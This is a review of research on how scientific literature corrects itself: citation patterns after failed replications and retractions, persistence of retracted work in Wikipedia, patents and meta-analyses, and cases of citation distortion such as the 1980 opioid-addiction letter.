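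Most people citing these papers may not have known about the replications. Von Hippel found that fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original study also cited its replication. This is partly because search engines such as Google Scholar rank older, heavily cited papers above newer ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Little Help to "Self-Correction"*. Someone who searches for a well-known effect will therefore find the original study before its replication.

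Citing researchers are less likely to have been unaware of the failed replications that Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) studied in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*. They chose five psychology papers whose findings had failed in prominent tests at many laboratories, with samples 23 to 211 times as large as the originals. They read 604 articles that cited the five papers shortly before or after the replications and judged whether each citation was favourable.

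One of the five was the 1998 ego depletion paper with the radishes and chocolates. 79% of citations to it were favourable before the test in 23 laboratories, and 77% were afterwards. Only about a fifth of the later articles citing it mentioned the test. A 1988 paper on facial feedback, the idea that people's expressions influence their feelings, lost somewhat more support. Its share of favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of citing articles that also cited the replication rose from 13% to 41%.

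Some of this loyalty may be reasonable, since a replication can also be flawed, as Baumeister and Vohs argued about the ego depletion test. But researchers who still believe a finding should at least say why. Of 60 articles that cited both studies and still favoured the original, only 31 offered any defence of it. Most of the arguments were that the studies used different methods or that the effect depended on particular conditions. Only three of the articles that defended an original study were by one of its authors.

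*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) found the clearest drop in citations, using 228 papers that had failed to replicate. The researchers modelled how citations to these papers normally rise and fall with age, then tested whether citations fell below that path after the failed replication. Papers that would have received about 24.1 citations a year received about 20.8, a drop of 14%. The shortfall grew over time. The immediate drop disappeared in one alternative model, but the growing shortfall appeared in all of them.

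### Economics

Economists more often recheck a published result by reanalysing data than by running a new experiment. In *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, Coupé and Reed (2022) collected 204 economics papers that somebody had tried to replicate. The replicators reported refuting the original in 111 cases, confirming it in 41 and finding mixed results in 52.

To estimate how often papers would have been cited without a replication, they searched 112,000 other papers for ones with nearly the same citations in each year before the replication appeared. For a paper with 2, 5 and 8 citations in successive years, they would prefer a match with 2, 6 and 7 to one with 1, 4 and 10, although all three total 15. They then compared the citations of refuted papers and other replicated papers with those of their matches over the next three years.

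Refutation did not detectably reduce a paper's citations. Estimates of its effect ranged from 0.4 fewer citations a year to 1.7 more, and the only statistically significant one was an increase. Papers with a replication, successful or not, gained between 0.5 and 2 citations a year relative to matched papers, perhaps because any replication draws attention to the original. Replicators may also pick papers whose influence is about to grow.

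Coupé and Reed's method is more informative about obscure papers than famous ones, because papers with hundreds of citations are hard to match closely. In their most closely matched sample, half of the replicated papers had six or fewer citations when the replication appeared, while the median for all 204 was 23. Coupé and Reed also caution that they could have missed a real penalty.

*Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examines 56 comments that the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, printed between 2010 and 2020 on papers it had published earlier. After a comment appeared, the original paper averaged 74 citations a year and the comment averaged seven. In 82% of cases, the original was cited more often per year after the comment than before it.

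Economists who should have known about the comments usually left them out too. The original authors cited their own criticised papers in 190 later articles, only 22 of which cited the comment. In the *Review* and two other journals from the same association, which include the field's main outlets for surveys of research, 41 of 205 references to the original papers came with a reference to the comment.

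A comment may reduce a paper's citations even if they keep rising, because they might have risen faster without it. Ankel-Peters and colleagues compared the 20 most cited papers with others from the same issues and saw similar trends. They also tested 40 papers individually. Citation growth slowed significantly after the comment for 23, but citations were clearly falling for only five. The slowdown may be a weak sign of correction, or just an effect of the papers' age.

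A comment is also weaker evidence against a finding than a failed replication in 23 laboratories. Some comments confirm the original result or challenge only part of it, and 37 of the 56 drew a reply from the original authors. When Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed both sides, the commenters were much more likely than the original authors to think that later papers should cite the comments. Even among comments that the original authors agreed were worth citing at least sometimes, most received at most about a tenth as many citations as the original paper.

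### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Papers | Compared with | Citations after failure or criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80, mixed fields | Papers that replicated | No significant change in the gap |
| Schafmeister | 95, psychology | Other papers | Little sign of a change |
| von Hippel | 98, psychology | Papers that replicated | 5% to 9% fewer, not significant |
| Hardwicke and colleagues | 5, psychology | Earlier citations and papers from the same journal and year | Small fall in favourable citations |
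| Clark and colleagues | 228, psychology | Expected path of the same papers | 14% fewer |
| Coupé and Reed | 204, economics | Matched papers and other replicated papers | No detectable fall |
| Ankel-Peters and colleagues | 53, economics | Earlier citations | No fall for most |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Von Hippel and Clark and colleagues both estimate a drop in citations, of 5% to 9% and 14% respectively, and a study of fewer than 100 papers could easily miss a drop of either size. Several of the other studies are also too small or imprecise to distinguish a modest drop from none.

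The choice of comparison group probably explains some of the remaining difference. Clark and colleagues compared papers that failed to replicate only with the citation path they expected for such papers, so they could not separate the effect of a failed replication from a wider loss of confidence. Many psychologists became warier of small studies after 2012 and might have stopped citing some of these papers anyway. Von Hippel compared papers that failed to replicate with papers from the same journals and year that replicated successfully. A general change in what psychologists cite would affect both groups and largely cancel out, leaving a smaller estimate.

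Time and publicity also matter. Researchers may need a year or more to write and publish a paper, so some articles that appear soon after a replication were finished before it. Clark and colleagues followed citations to the end of 2022, while most of the other studies stopped in 2018 or 2019 or followed papers for only a few years. Clark and colleagues' sample also included failed replications published as separate papers. The psychology project reported its replications together and emphasised the overall success rate, so a reader could remember that rate without learning which studies had failed.

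Studies that count only total citations understate any loss of trust, because some later citations are critical, but probably only modestly, since critical citations are rare. If 12% of later citations acknowledge a failure, as in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample, and the total falls by 14%, about three-quarters of the original number of citations remain with no mention of the problem. That is a rough figure from two different samples, but it suggests that the correction lag after a failed replication is usually many years.

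### A larger test

A bigger study may settle some of these differences. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, 2026) analyses more than 1,000 replications from many fields, drawn from FORRT's library of replication attempts. It uses similar papers as controls to estimate how many citations a paper would have received without the failed replication. It also tests whether the effect depends on features such as the journal's rank or whether the paper is free to read. The team presented preliminary results at a conference in May 2026, but the published abstract gives no figures.

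The library now holds more than 2,100 pairs of original and replication studies, but in Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler's *Did you know this study was replicated?*, its organisers warn that it is neither comprehensive nor representative. Researchers don't choose studies to replicate at random, and the replications in the library are mostly those explicitly labelled as such.

A randomised trial by the same team, listed in FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, could show more directly why people ignore failed replications. The team will notify some preprint authors, whose papers are posted before peer review, about replication studies. If those authors then cite the replications and the others don't, much of the neglect comes from not knowing the replications exist. If notified authors still don't cite them, better search tools will do little to shorten the correction lag.

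## Why do retracted papers keep being cited?

A failed replication seems to reduce a paper's citations by between 5% and 14%. A retraction is a stronger signal, since the journal itself withdraws the paper, and it typically reduces citations by well over half. But researchers rarely stop citing a retracted paper altogether, and few of those who still cite it mention the retraction.

### How far citations fall

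As with failed replications, comparing a paper's citations before and after retraction can mislead, because citations normally rise and then fall as a paper ages. A paper retracted in its sixth year might have lost citations anyway, while one retracted in its first year would normally have gained them. Researchers therefore compare retracted papers with unretracted papers of the same age, usually from the same journal.

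According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog about academic publishing, *Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) studied 677 retractions of biomedical papers, using the papers printed just before and after each retracted one as controls. Retraction cut yearly citations by 65% relative to the controls. The fall was 50% in the first year and 72% by the tenth.

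*Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number of controls. The retracted papers averaged 4.85 citations a year before retraction and 1.93 afterwards, a fall of 60%. Over the same period, the controls' average rose from 3.88 to 4.73. If citations to the retracted papers had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about 5.9 a year, so retraction reduced citations by about 67%.

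The largest comparison, *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026), followed 11,788 retracted biomedical papers and found much the same. They had about 1.3 times as many citations as their controls before retraction, 0.66 times as many in the first year after it and 0.47 times as many in the second. Relative to the controls, their citations therefore fell by about half in the first year and by a total of 64% by the second.

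| Study | Retracted papers | Fall relative to controls |
|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | 677 | 65% overall |
| Kühberger and colleagues | Over 3,000 | About 67% over five years |
| Mohasel Arjomandi | 11,788 | About 64% by the second year |

The three samples overlap, so they are not fully independent, but the agreement is still impressive.

Some studies report no fall in citations after retraction because of how they count them. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that the median number of citations since retraction grew from 1 after six months to 23 after 66 months, and presents this as a sign that retraction had not reduced citations. But these are running totals, which cannot fall even if the papers are cited less often. Yearly figures can also mislead without controls. Kühberger and colleagues found that citations of papers retracted within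 two years of publication rose after retraction, from 0.62 a year to 1.53, but citations of the control papers rose from 0.57 to 5.09.

A control group doesn't show how retraction affects citations if researchers compare only the years after retraction. Neale and colleagues compared those years and found no significant difference between retracted papers and controls. Furman, replying to a question on The Scholarly Kitchen, explained that the retracted papers had been cited more than the controls before retraction. For example, if a retracted paper drops from 12 citations a year to 4 while its control stays at 4, the two have the same citation rate afterwards, even though the retracted paper's rate has fallen by two-thirds.

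### The trials of one nutrition researcher

The strongest evidence against a fall in citations comes from a 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland, described in Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*. They tracked 172 papers on clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, an Iranian nutrition researcher, after reporting concerns about them to the journals in 2019. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, issued expressions of concern for 38 and attached other notices to 41. The remaining 70 had no notice.

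Citations peaked between 45 and 65 months after publication and then declined at similar rates for papers with and without notices. The notices came an average of five years after publication, around the time citations peaked, so a simple comparison of citations before and after a notice might have made a decline due to age look like an effect of the notice.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of retraction. The papers without notices are by the same author, so if researchers who heard about the case stopped citing all of his work, citations to both groups would fall together. Also, only 23 of the papers were retracted, and Studd's team says many of the milder notices appeared only on journal web pages and never reached the databases that researchers search.

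The team argues that its result should generalise, because the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who studies retractions, is less convinced. The larger studies support her doubts. Lateness alone can't explain the Asemi result, because Kühberger and colleagues found that citations fell clearly even for papers retracted more than two years after publication, from 5.46 a year to 2.15, while the controls stayed at about 4.5. The Asemi case probably shows what happens when warnings are late, mild and hard to see.

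Some papers are also cited far more after retraction than the averages suggest. Kühberger and colleagues describe a *Science* paper that was retracted in 2007, two years after publication. It received 232 citations before retraction and 1,192 after.

### How many citing researchers acknowledge the retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, looked at what researchers write when they cite retracted work. They started with 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed and found 13,252 passages citing them in open-access articles published after the year of retraction. They searched in and around each passage for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", and checked the matches by hand to exclude unrelated phrases such as "withdrawal symptoms". They also counted articles that cited the retraction notice.

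Only 722 of the passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The others cited the papers much as earlier articles had, mostly in introductions and discussions.

This figure measures acknowledgement, and an author could know about a retraction without acknowledging it. But most authors probably didn't know. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (Sharma and Khurana, 2025) cites a study in anaesthesia and intensive care in which 89% of authors were unaware that they had cited a retracted paper. Authors have a reason to say they didn't know, so the true share may be lower.

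News of a retraction presumably reaches more than one researcher in twenty, because many of those who learn of it drop the citation and so aren't counted in the rate of acknowledgement. Suppose a paper would have had 100 more citations without its retraction. If retraction removes 60 to 67 of them, the rate is calculated only from the 33 to 40 that remain, about two of which mention the retraction.

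Publicity makes a large difference to how retracted papers are cited. In earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider collected, 47.5% of sampled citations to two retracted COVID-19 papers acknowledged the retraction, compared with about 1% of citations to 54 retracted radiology papers. Most works that cited Wakefield's paper after 2010 mentioned a retraction. Retracted trials lost more citations when the news media had covered the case.

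Although each retraction works fairly well, more papers now cite retracted work, partly because there are many more retracted papers to cite. In *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, Cabanac and Weber-Boer counted 674 biomedical papers in 2005 that cited work already retracted and 13,927 in 2024, a rise from about 0.2% to 1.4% of all biomedical papers. Support from a major funder doesn't seem to prevent this, since Mohasel Arjomandi found that papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health cited retracted work as often as other papers did.

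### A falsified trial, eleven years later

In December 2005 Wataru Matsuyama and colleagues reported in the journal *Chest* that, in their trial, a diet rich in omega-3 fats reduced inflammation in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a serious lung condition. The journal retracted the paper in October 2008, after Matsuyama's university found that he had falsified data.

Schneider and several colleagues followed the paper's citations until the end of 2019. Hsiao and Schneider report that only five of the 112 later citations the team could examine mentioned the retraction, and team members wrote three of those five. Forty-four of the other 107 described the trial's methods or results, so their readers could pick up the false finding without opening the original. In one database, citations doubled from 7 in the two years before the retraction to 14 in the two years after.

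Anyone who looked the paper up could easily have missed the retraction. The team checked 12 digital platforms and found no warning on any full-text copy. On ScienceDirect, run by the journal's then publisher, Elsevier, a search for the paper's title listed the retraction notice as result 82 of 194. In 2019 another Elsevier journal published an article that cited the trial. No other trial had addressed quite the same question, so researchers who wanted to support the claim had nothing equally strong to cite instead.

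### Five reasons for citing a retracted paper

Some citing articles were already in press when the retraction appeared. Medical journals take a median of 224 days from submission to publication, and one article took 1,034 days. This delay helps explain why citations fall further in the second year after retraction than in the first, but it can't explain a citation ten years later. To allow for the delay, Hsiao and Schneider excluded citations from the calendar year of the retraction, and still found that about 95% of citing passages failed to acknowledge the retraction.

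Saved copies last much longer. A researcher who downloaded a paper before its retraction has little reason to visit the journal's website again. Phil Davis, who wrote the post on The Scholarly Kitchen, found many retracted papers on laboratory websites, in library repositories and in researchers' personal collections.

Even people who check whether a paper has been retracted can miss the retraction if it is poorly labelled. Hsiao and Schneider describe a check of 150 retracted papers. Publishers had labelled 88% of the PDFs as retracted. PubMed labelled all 150, but CINAHL, a nursing database, labelled none.

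Some researchers probably copy references from other papers' lists without reading the originals. This is hard to prove, because a copied reference looks like any other, but citation patterns suggest shallow use. In one sample described on The Scholarly Kitchen, 78% of citations to retracted papers were background mentions, while 16% made substantive use of the paper. Among the articles that Hsiao and Schneider studied, 79% of those published after a retraction mentioned the retracted paper only once, compared with 70% of those published before it.

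Finally, some researchers cite retracted papers deliberately, often for good reasons. A historian of the vaccine scare has to cite Wakefield, and a reviewer may need to explain why a trial was left out. Among the 722 passages that acknowledged a retraction, 63% discussed the paper as related work, 9% used it as an example of bad science and 5% explained its exclusion. Only 3% used something from it, such as a method. Some retractions also leave the findings intact, for instance when the dispute was over authorship. Madlock-Brown and Eichmann found that authors citing their own retracted work accounted for only 5% of citations after retraction, though just a tenth of these also cited the notice.

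### Wikipedia, patents and medical reviews

Retracted research also reaches people who never read journals. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found 1,181 citations to retracted papers on the English-language site. Editors added 608 of them before the retraction and 237 after it without a warning in the text. For the remaining 336 (28%), editors noted the retraction from the start.

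The median time to correct a problem citation was 3.68 years, counted from the retraction or from when the citation was added to the page, whichever came later. The researchers had a complete list of problem citations, so they could include those that nobody had fixed, which studies of the time to retraction cannot do. When they collected their data in October 2024, 32.9% of the problem citations were still uncorrected. They used a strict standard that did not count a warning in the reference list alone as a correction.

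The median time to correct a citation was 228 days in the physical sciences but 1,846 days in the health sciences, where a wrong claim may do more harm. Citations to heavily cited papers also took longer to correct, perhaps because Wikipedia editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. Laura Kurek, who researches how Wikipedia's volunteers maintain articles, points out in Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* that fewer than 0.1% of the scientific papers cited on Wikipedia are retracted. Haohan Shi, who led the study, replies that this mainly reflects how rare retractions are.

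Patents are harder to correct. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* describes a study by Hana Kim, who found 401 such patents among 136,162 that cite at least one paper. The retraction came before the patent application in 195 cases, during examination in 92 and after the grant in 114. Kim looked closely at 39 influential patents and judged that 19 relied substantially on the retracted work.

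An inventor with more than a hundred US patents objected in the comments that applicants must disclose relevant earlier work whether or not a journal has retracted it. That is a good reason to cite a retracted paper, but it doesn't defend a patent whose own claims depend on the retracted result. The United States has no procedure for retracting a patent. The patent office can attach a certificate of correction, but this leaves the original text unchanged, so the correction lag may never end.

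Citing retracted trials matters more in systematic reviews, which combine trials to guide treatment. Prescrire, a French journal about medicines, describes an analysis of 50 reviews that had included retracted trials. Cochrane groups produced 36 of them, and 13 of the 50 were published after the retraction. Removing the retracted trials changed whether the result was statistically significant in 11% of the meta-analyses, the pooled calculations within the reviews, and changed the size of the main effect by at least half in 12 of them.

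A larger analysis, also described by Prescrire, covered 3,902 meta-analyses in 847 reviews. Excluding the retracted trials changed the conclusions of 218 meta-analyses, or about 6%, and these changes affected 157 clinical guidelines.

### Do alerts and flags work?

Software can now warn researchers about retractions automatically. Zotero, a program for storing and formatting references, has checked users' libraries against Retraction Watch's database since 2019. EndNote, a similar program, also has a retraction alert. These alerts are promising because they can reach researchers who rely on a saved copy of a paper. Crossmark, a button on many articles, shows a paper's current status, but only to readers who click it.

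Retraction alerts depend on the data the software receives. A commenter on Retraction Watch downloaded records for 47 retracted papers in bulk from Web of Science, a large citation database. The retractions appeared only in the article-type field, and EndNote, a reference manager, gave no warning.

No published trial seems to have tested whether reference-manager alerts reduce citations to retracted work. Studies of simpler labels are discouraging. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports a median of one later citation per paper whether or not the title included the word "retraction", but with so few citations, a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Hsiao and Schneider found their 7,813 papers by searching for PubMed's retraction label, so a clear label in the main biomedical database is evidently not enough to stop the citations.

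The evidence from Wikipedia is more encouraging. RetractionBot compares the site's references with Retraction Watch's database and flags any matches. Shi and colleagues found that editors corrected citations faster once the bot had flagged them. They accounted for the time a citation must stay uncorrected before the bot can find it. But the bot didn't flag citations at random, so other changes on the site may explain part of the difference.

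Personal warnings have had a more rigorous test, with poor results. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, identified 88 reviews and guidelines that had used 27 retracted trials from one research group. They judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45, in most cases substantially. They then emailed warnings about 86 of the publications, randomly varying how many authors they contacted and whether they included the journal's editor.

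Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62% but did not lead to more corrections. Including the editor made no clear difference to replies or corrections. A year later, only nine of the publications had been corrected. Every team received at least one email, so the trial can't show how many would have acted without any. But many authors replied and still corrected nothing, so ignorance was clearly not the only obstacle.

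It may be easier to stop citations of retracted papers before publication, and Cabanac and Weber-Boer recommend that journals check reference lists for them. Of the 110,492 biomedical papers they found citing retracted work, more than half appeared in journals owned by four publishers, so a few companies could make a large difference. A cited paper may be retracted while the paper citing it is under review, so journals would need to repeat the check just before publication.

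Cabanac also runs the Feet of Clay Detector, which finds published articles that cite retracted work, and he has posted public comments on more than 1,700 of these articles. Mohasel Arjomandi tested whether such citations can identify papers that are themselves unsound. He examined 10.5 million biomedical papers using only information available in January 2024, then checked which ones journals had retracted by October 2026.

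Of papers with one retracted reference, 0.27% were later retracted, compared with 0.035% of papers with none. Some of that gap arose because retractions cluster in particular journals, but even within the same journal and year, papers citing retracted work had about three times the odds of retraction. Yet 84% of the papers that journals later retracted cited no retracted work. Of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references, only nine were retracted over the same period, partly because many were review articles with very long reference lists. A retracted reference is therefore a good reason to recheck what a paper takes from that source, but weak evidence that the paper itself is unsound.

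## How do chains of citation turn weak evidence into accepted fact?

A retraction warns careful readers, but many weak claims are never retracted, and they look better established each time somebody repeats them. Citation distortion means citing a claim in a way that makes it look better supported than it is. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced it through the whole literature on one medical claim.

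### A protein in muscle

Inclusion body myositis is a disease that weakens the muscles. Many specialists believed that patients' muscle fibres produce amyloid beta, the protein suspected in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. The belief appeared in at least 200 articles and guided treatment trials.

Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, began with 766 papers in PubMed that might mention the protein or its precursors in connection with muscle disease. He found 242 that discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. From these he collected every statement about the claim and the references given for each statement, which gave him 675 citations. He classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and recorded which papers contained data from patients' muscle and which were reviews or experiments on animals and cells. A colleague checked 17% of this work, including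 all the papers with patient data.

He then ranked the papers by authority, using a method like the one search engines use for web pages. All of the top ten supported the claim, but only four contained patient data. Those four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same results. None included a count of the affected fibres.

Six other papers contained patient data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers and showed that precursors of the protein also appear in other muscle diseases.

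One of the three forms of distortion Greenberg described was citation bias, the neglect of critical papers. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to patient data, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Nobody had published a criticism of the six that would justify ignoring them. The laboratory behind the supportive papers never cited one of its own critical papers, though it made 104 citations to other patient data.

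Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another through their references. If five new papers each cite a review that cites four data papers, they add 20 paths to the data but no new evidence. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553, while critical paths reached 28. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths.

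Invention means creating a fact through citation alone. One paper had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but dropped the hedge, stating that the deposits appear before other damage. In another case, researchers found neither amyloid beta nor its precursor in three of five patients. In the remaining two, they found the protein or its precursor in only a few fibres. Three papers cited this result as confirmation of the claim, and those citations eventually became part of 7,848 supportive citation paths.

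The distortions also reached funding applications. Greenberg obtained nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and found bias or invention in eight. One justified its focus on amyloid beta by stating as fact that the protein's precursor accumulates early, but the papers it cited had only proposed this or called it likely.

Greenberg did no experiments on muscle and studied only one claim, so his analysis can't show whether that claim is false or how common such distortion is. Citing reviews is normal, and sound claims gather long citation paths too, but the neglect of the critical papers is harder to excuse. When Greenberg simulated a network in which supportive statements also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time, five of the six critical papers gained authority status.

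Many of the researchers involved may have acted in good faith. No review mentioned the critical data, so a newcomer who relied on reviews would not have known about them. Greenberg suggests that the belief was an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view because that seems safer than trusting their own knowledge. Repeating an accepted claim also makes a paper easier to publish and a grant easier to win.

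A similar pattern appears in research on surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 papers whose authors cited one another heavily. Only two of those papers cited a paper that questioned whether the operation works. The researchers who mapped the network criticize the evidence for this surgery, but the citation count doesn't depend on their opinion.

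### Five sentences about addiction

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. The records showed addiction in only four patients with no history of it. Porter and Jick concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. They did not report doses, length of treatment or what happened after patients went home.

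*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of the letter, compared with a median of 11 for eleven other letters that the journal printed around the same time. Two reviewers independently judged how each article described the letter. They found that 72.2% of the articles cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 80.8% did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Citations rose considerably after 1995, when OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, came on the market. Doctors prescribed such drugs for months or years to people with bad backs or arthritis, though the letter contained no evidence about that use.

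Some descriptions went much further. CBS News quotes an article that described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". In 2001 *Time* magazine called the letter a "landmark study". The CBS report on this misuse itself misstates the number of patients who received the drugs, giving nearly 40,000 instead of 11,882.

Many people who cited the letter had probably never read it. The journal did not put its full archive online until 2010, and the title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", doesn't mention that the patients were hospitalized. Anyone who read the letter could have quickly spotted the misuse, yet the journal didn't add a warning until 2017, 37 years after publication. By then, far fewer authors were citing the letter with approval. Jick told reporters he was "essentially mortified" that drug companies had used it to promote their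 products.

Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. More than 183,000 people in the United States died from prescription opioids between 1999 and 2015. In 2007 the maker of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. The letter was useful to the manufacturers, but we can't tell from a citation count how many prescriptions it caused, and they might have found another source without it.

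"Pseudoaddiction", another reassuring idea, spread through the same field with even less evidence. The term, coined in 1989, describes patients who seem addicted but supposedly just need more pain relief. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found that 224 articles had discussed it by 2014. Only 18 contributed to the idea or questioned it, all with anecdotes or theory, and none tested it empirically.

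### A model of how false claims win acceptance

The critical papers Greenberg examined were published, but negative results can also go unpublished. In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) modeled mathematically what happens when they do. In the model, researchers test one claim repeatedly, and readers update their belief with each published result. Testing stops when readers become confident enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it.

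Each test can go wrong in two ways. If the claim is false, a test still comes out positive with probability α. If the claim is true, a test still comes out negative with probability β. Readers know both error rates and update by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to write in terms of odds (a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1):

- After a positive result, new odds = old odds × (1 − β) / α
- After a negative result, new odds = old odds × β / (1 − α)

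Nissen and colleagues work with the logarithm of the odds, so that each published result adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.2, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16 and a negative result divides them by 4.75. A reader who starts at even odds is 94% confident after one positive result. If a negative result follows, confidence drops to 77%.

This rule works well if readers see every result, but in the model some results are missing and readers don't realise it. Suppose researchers test a false claim 100 times and get the expected 5 positive and 95 negative results. If journals publish all the positives but only about one negative in 20, readers see five of each. Readers who start at even odds then multiply by 16 five times and divide by 4.75 five times, which leaves them with odds of more than 400 to 1 in favour of the false claim.

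The model's equations give the chance that readers eventually accept a false claim, assuming the same error rates and a starting belief of 50%. Readers accept the claim when their belief rises above 90% and reject it when their belief falls below 10%. A stricter version uses thresholds of 99.9% and 0.1%.

| Share of negative results published | Chance of acceptance, 90% standard | Chance of acceptance, 99.9% standard |
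|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 28% | About 6% |
| 10% | 49% | About 45% |
| 5% | 73% | About 90% |

Demanding more evidence helps a great deal when journals publish most results, but makes matters worse when they publish only 5% of negative results. With these error rates, the effect reverses when journals publish about 9% of negative results. Below that, the average published result raises belief in a false claim, so more research makes people more convinced of it. True claims are unlikely to be rejected, because hiding negative results can only make them look stronger.

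Real publication rates can be close to this turning point. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Companies and researchers had published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive. Of the 24 negative trials, they had published only three as negative and another five as positive. If the same rates applied to 100 tests of a false claim, readers would see roughly 25 positive results and 12 negative ones. The early failures to replicate elderly priming were also published as discoveries about when priming works, so a reader could easily have counted them as support.

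Biased analysis has a similar effect, because it produces more false positives than readers expect. If the true false positive rate is 25% but readers assume it is 5%, journals would have to publish nearly 60% of negative results before the average published result weakened belief in a false claim.

The model is much simpler than real science, where readers can discount small studies or suspect that failures are missing, and tests vary in quality. Journals may also become more willing to publish negative results once a claim is famous, because contradicting it is then newsworthy. Nissen and colleagues found that this change greatly reduces the acceptance of false claims in the model. As an example of the change, they cite research on whether symmetrical animals attract more mates. The first papers all reported strong effects, and negative findings appeared later, once the idea was established.

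That correction works only if people notice the negative results. In Greenberg's network, a critical paper received about 4% as many citations as a supportive one. If citations roughly reflect what readers come across, the effect on belief would have been much like leaving 96% of negative results unpublished.

### Retracted work at second hand

Researchers who cite retracted papers rarely mention the retraction, and others may then cite those researchers' papers. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) followed such chains for up to six steps from 39,449 retracted papers. It defined harm as a shortfall in a paper's citations compared with papers from the same journals and fields. In the fourth year after publication, the median shortfall was 19% for papers that cited retracted work directly and 47% for papers six steps away.

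Huang and colleagues conclude that harm grows with citation distance from a retracted paper, but their figures are weak evidence for this. The figures show a shortfall in citations, and a paper can lose citations without repeating the error. If ten papers cite each paper, six steps lead to a million papers, most of which will have nothing to do with the retracted result. It would be strange if they were harmed more than the papers that used it directly. Part of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because a few papers collect most citations, so the typical paper in any group falls below the average.

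Citation records can also hide an author's reliance on a second-hand account. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* examines authors who learn of a paper through a later one but cite only the original. If the later paper distorts the original, the distortion can spread even though every reference appears to lead directly to the source.

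Retracted trials are easier to trace through meta-analyses, because anyone with the data can remove a trial and recalculate the result. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, the analysis that Prescrire described. The team searched everything that cited 1,330 retracted trials for reviews that had pooled their data. It found 312 of the trials in more than 4,000 meta-analyses, and the other three-quarters or so in none. The team then reran the meta-analyses it could reproduce exactly, without the retracted trials.

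| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Size of effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |
| Effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| Both direction and significance changed | 3.9% |

These shares are adjusted because one trial or review can supply many meta-analyses, so the last row is below the unadjusted 6% given earlier. Small meta-analyses were more fragile than large ones. Effects changed direction more often for side effects (11.6%) than for benefits (8.0%).

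Some of these changes would probably have happened even if the retracted trials had been sound, because removing any trial can change a borderline result. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that significance changed in 15.7% of meta-analyses when the retraction involved a data problem and in 16.0% when it didn't. The study therefore shows how many conclusions depended on retracted trials, not how many were false.

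Other estimates of how much retracted work affects meta-analyses vary widely. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes one study of 229 meta-analyses, in which removing retracted work made no significant difference, and another of 22, in which removing it changed the results of more than half. In a meta-analysis of ivermectin for COVID-19, removing two publications eliminated the apparent reduction in deaths.

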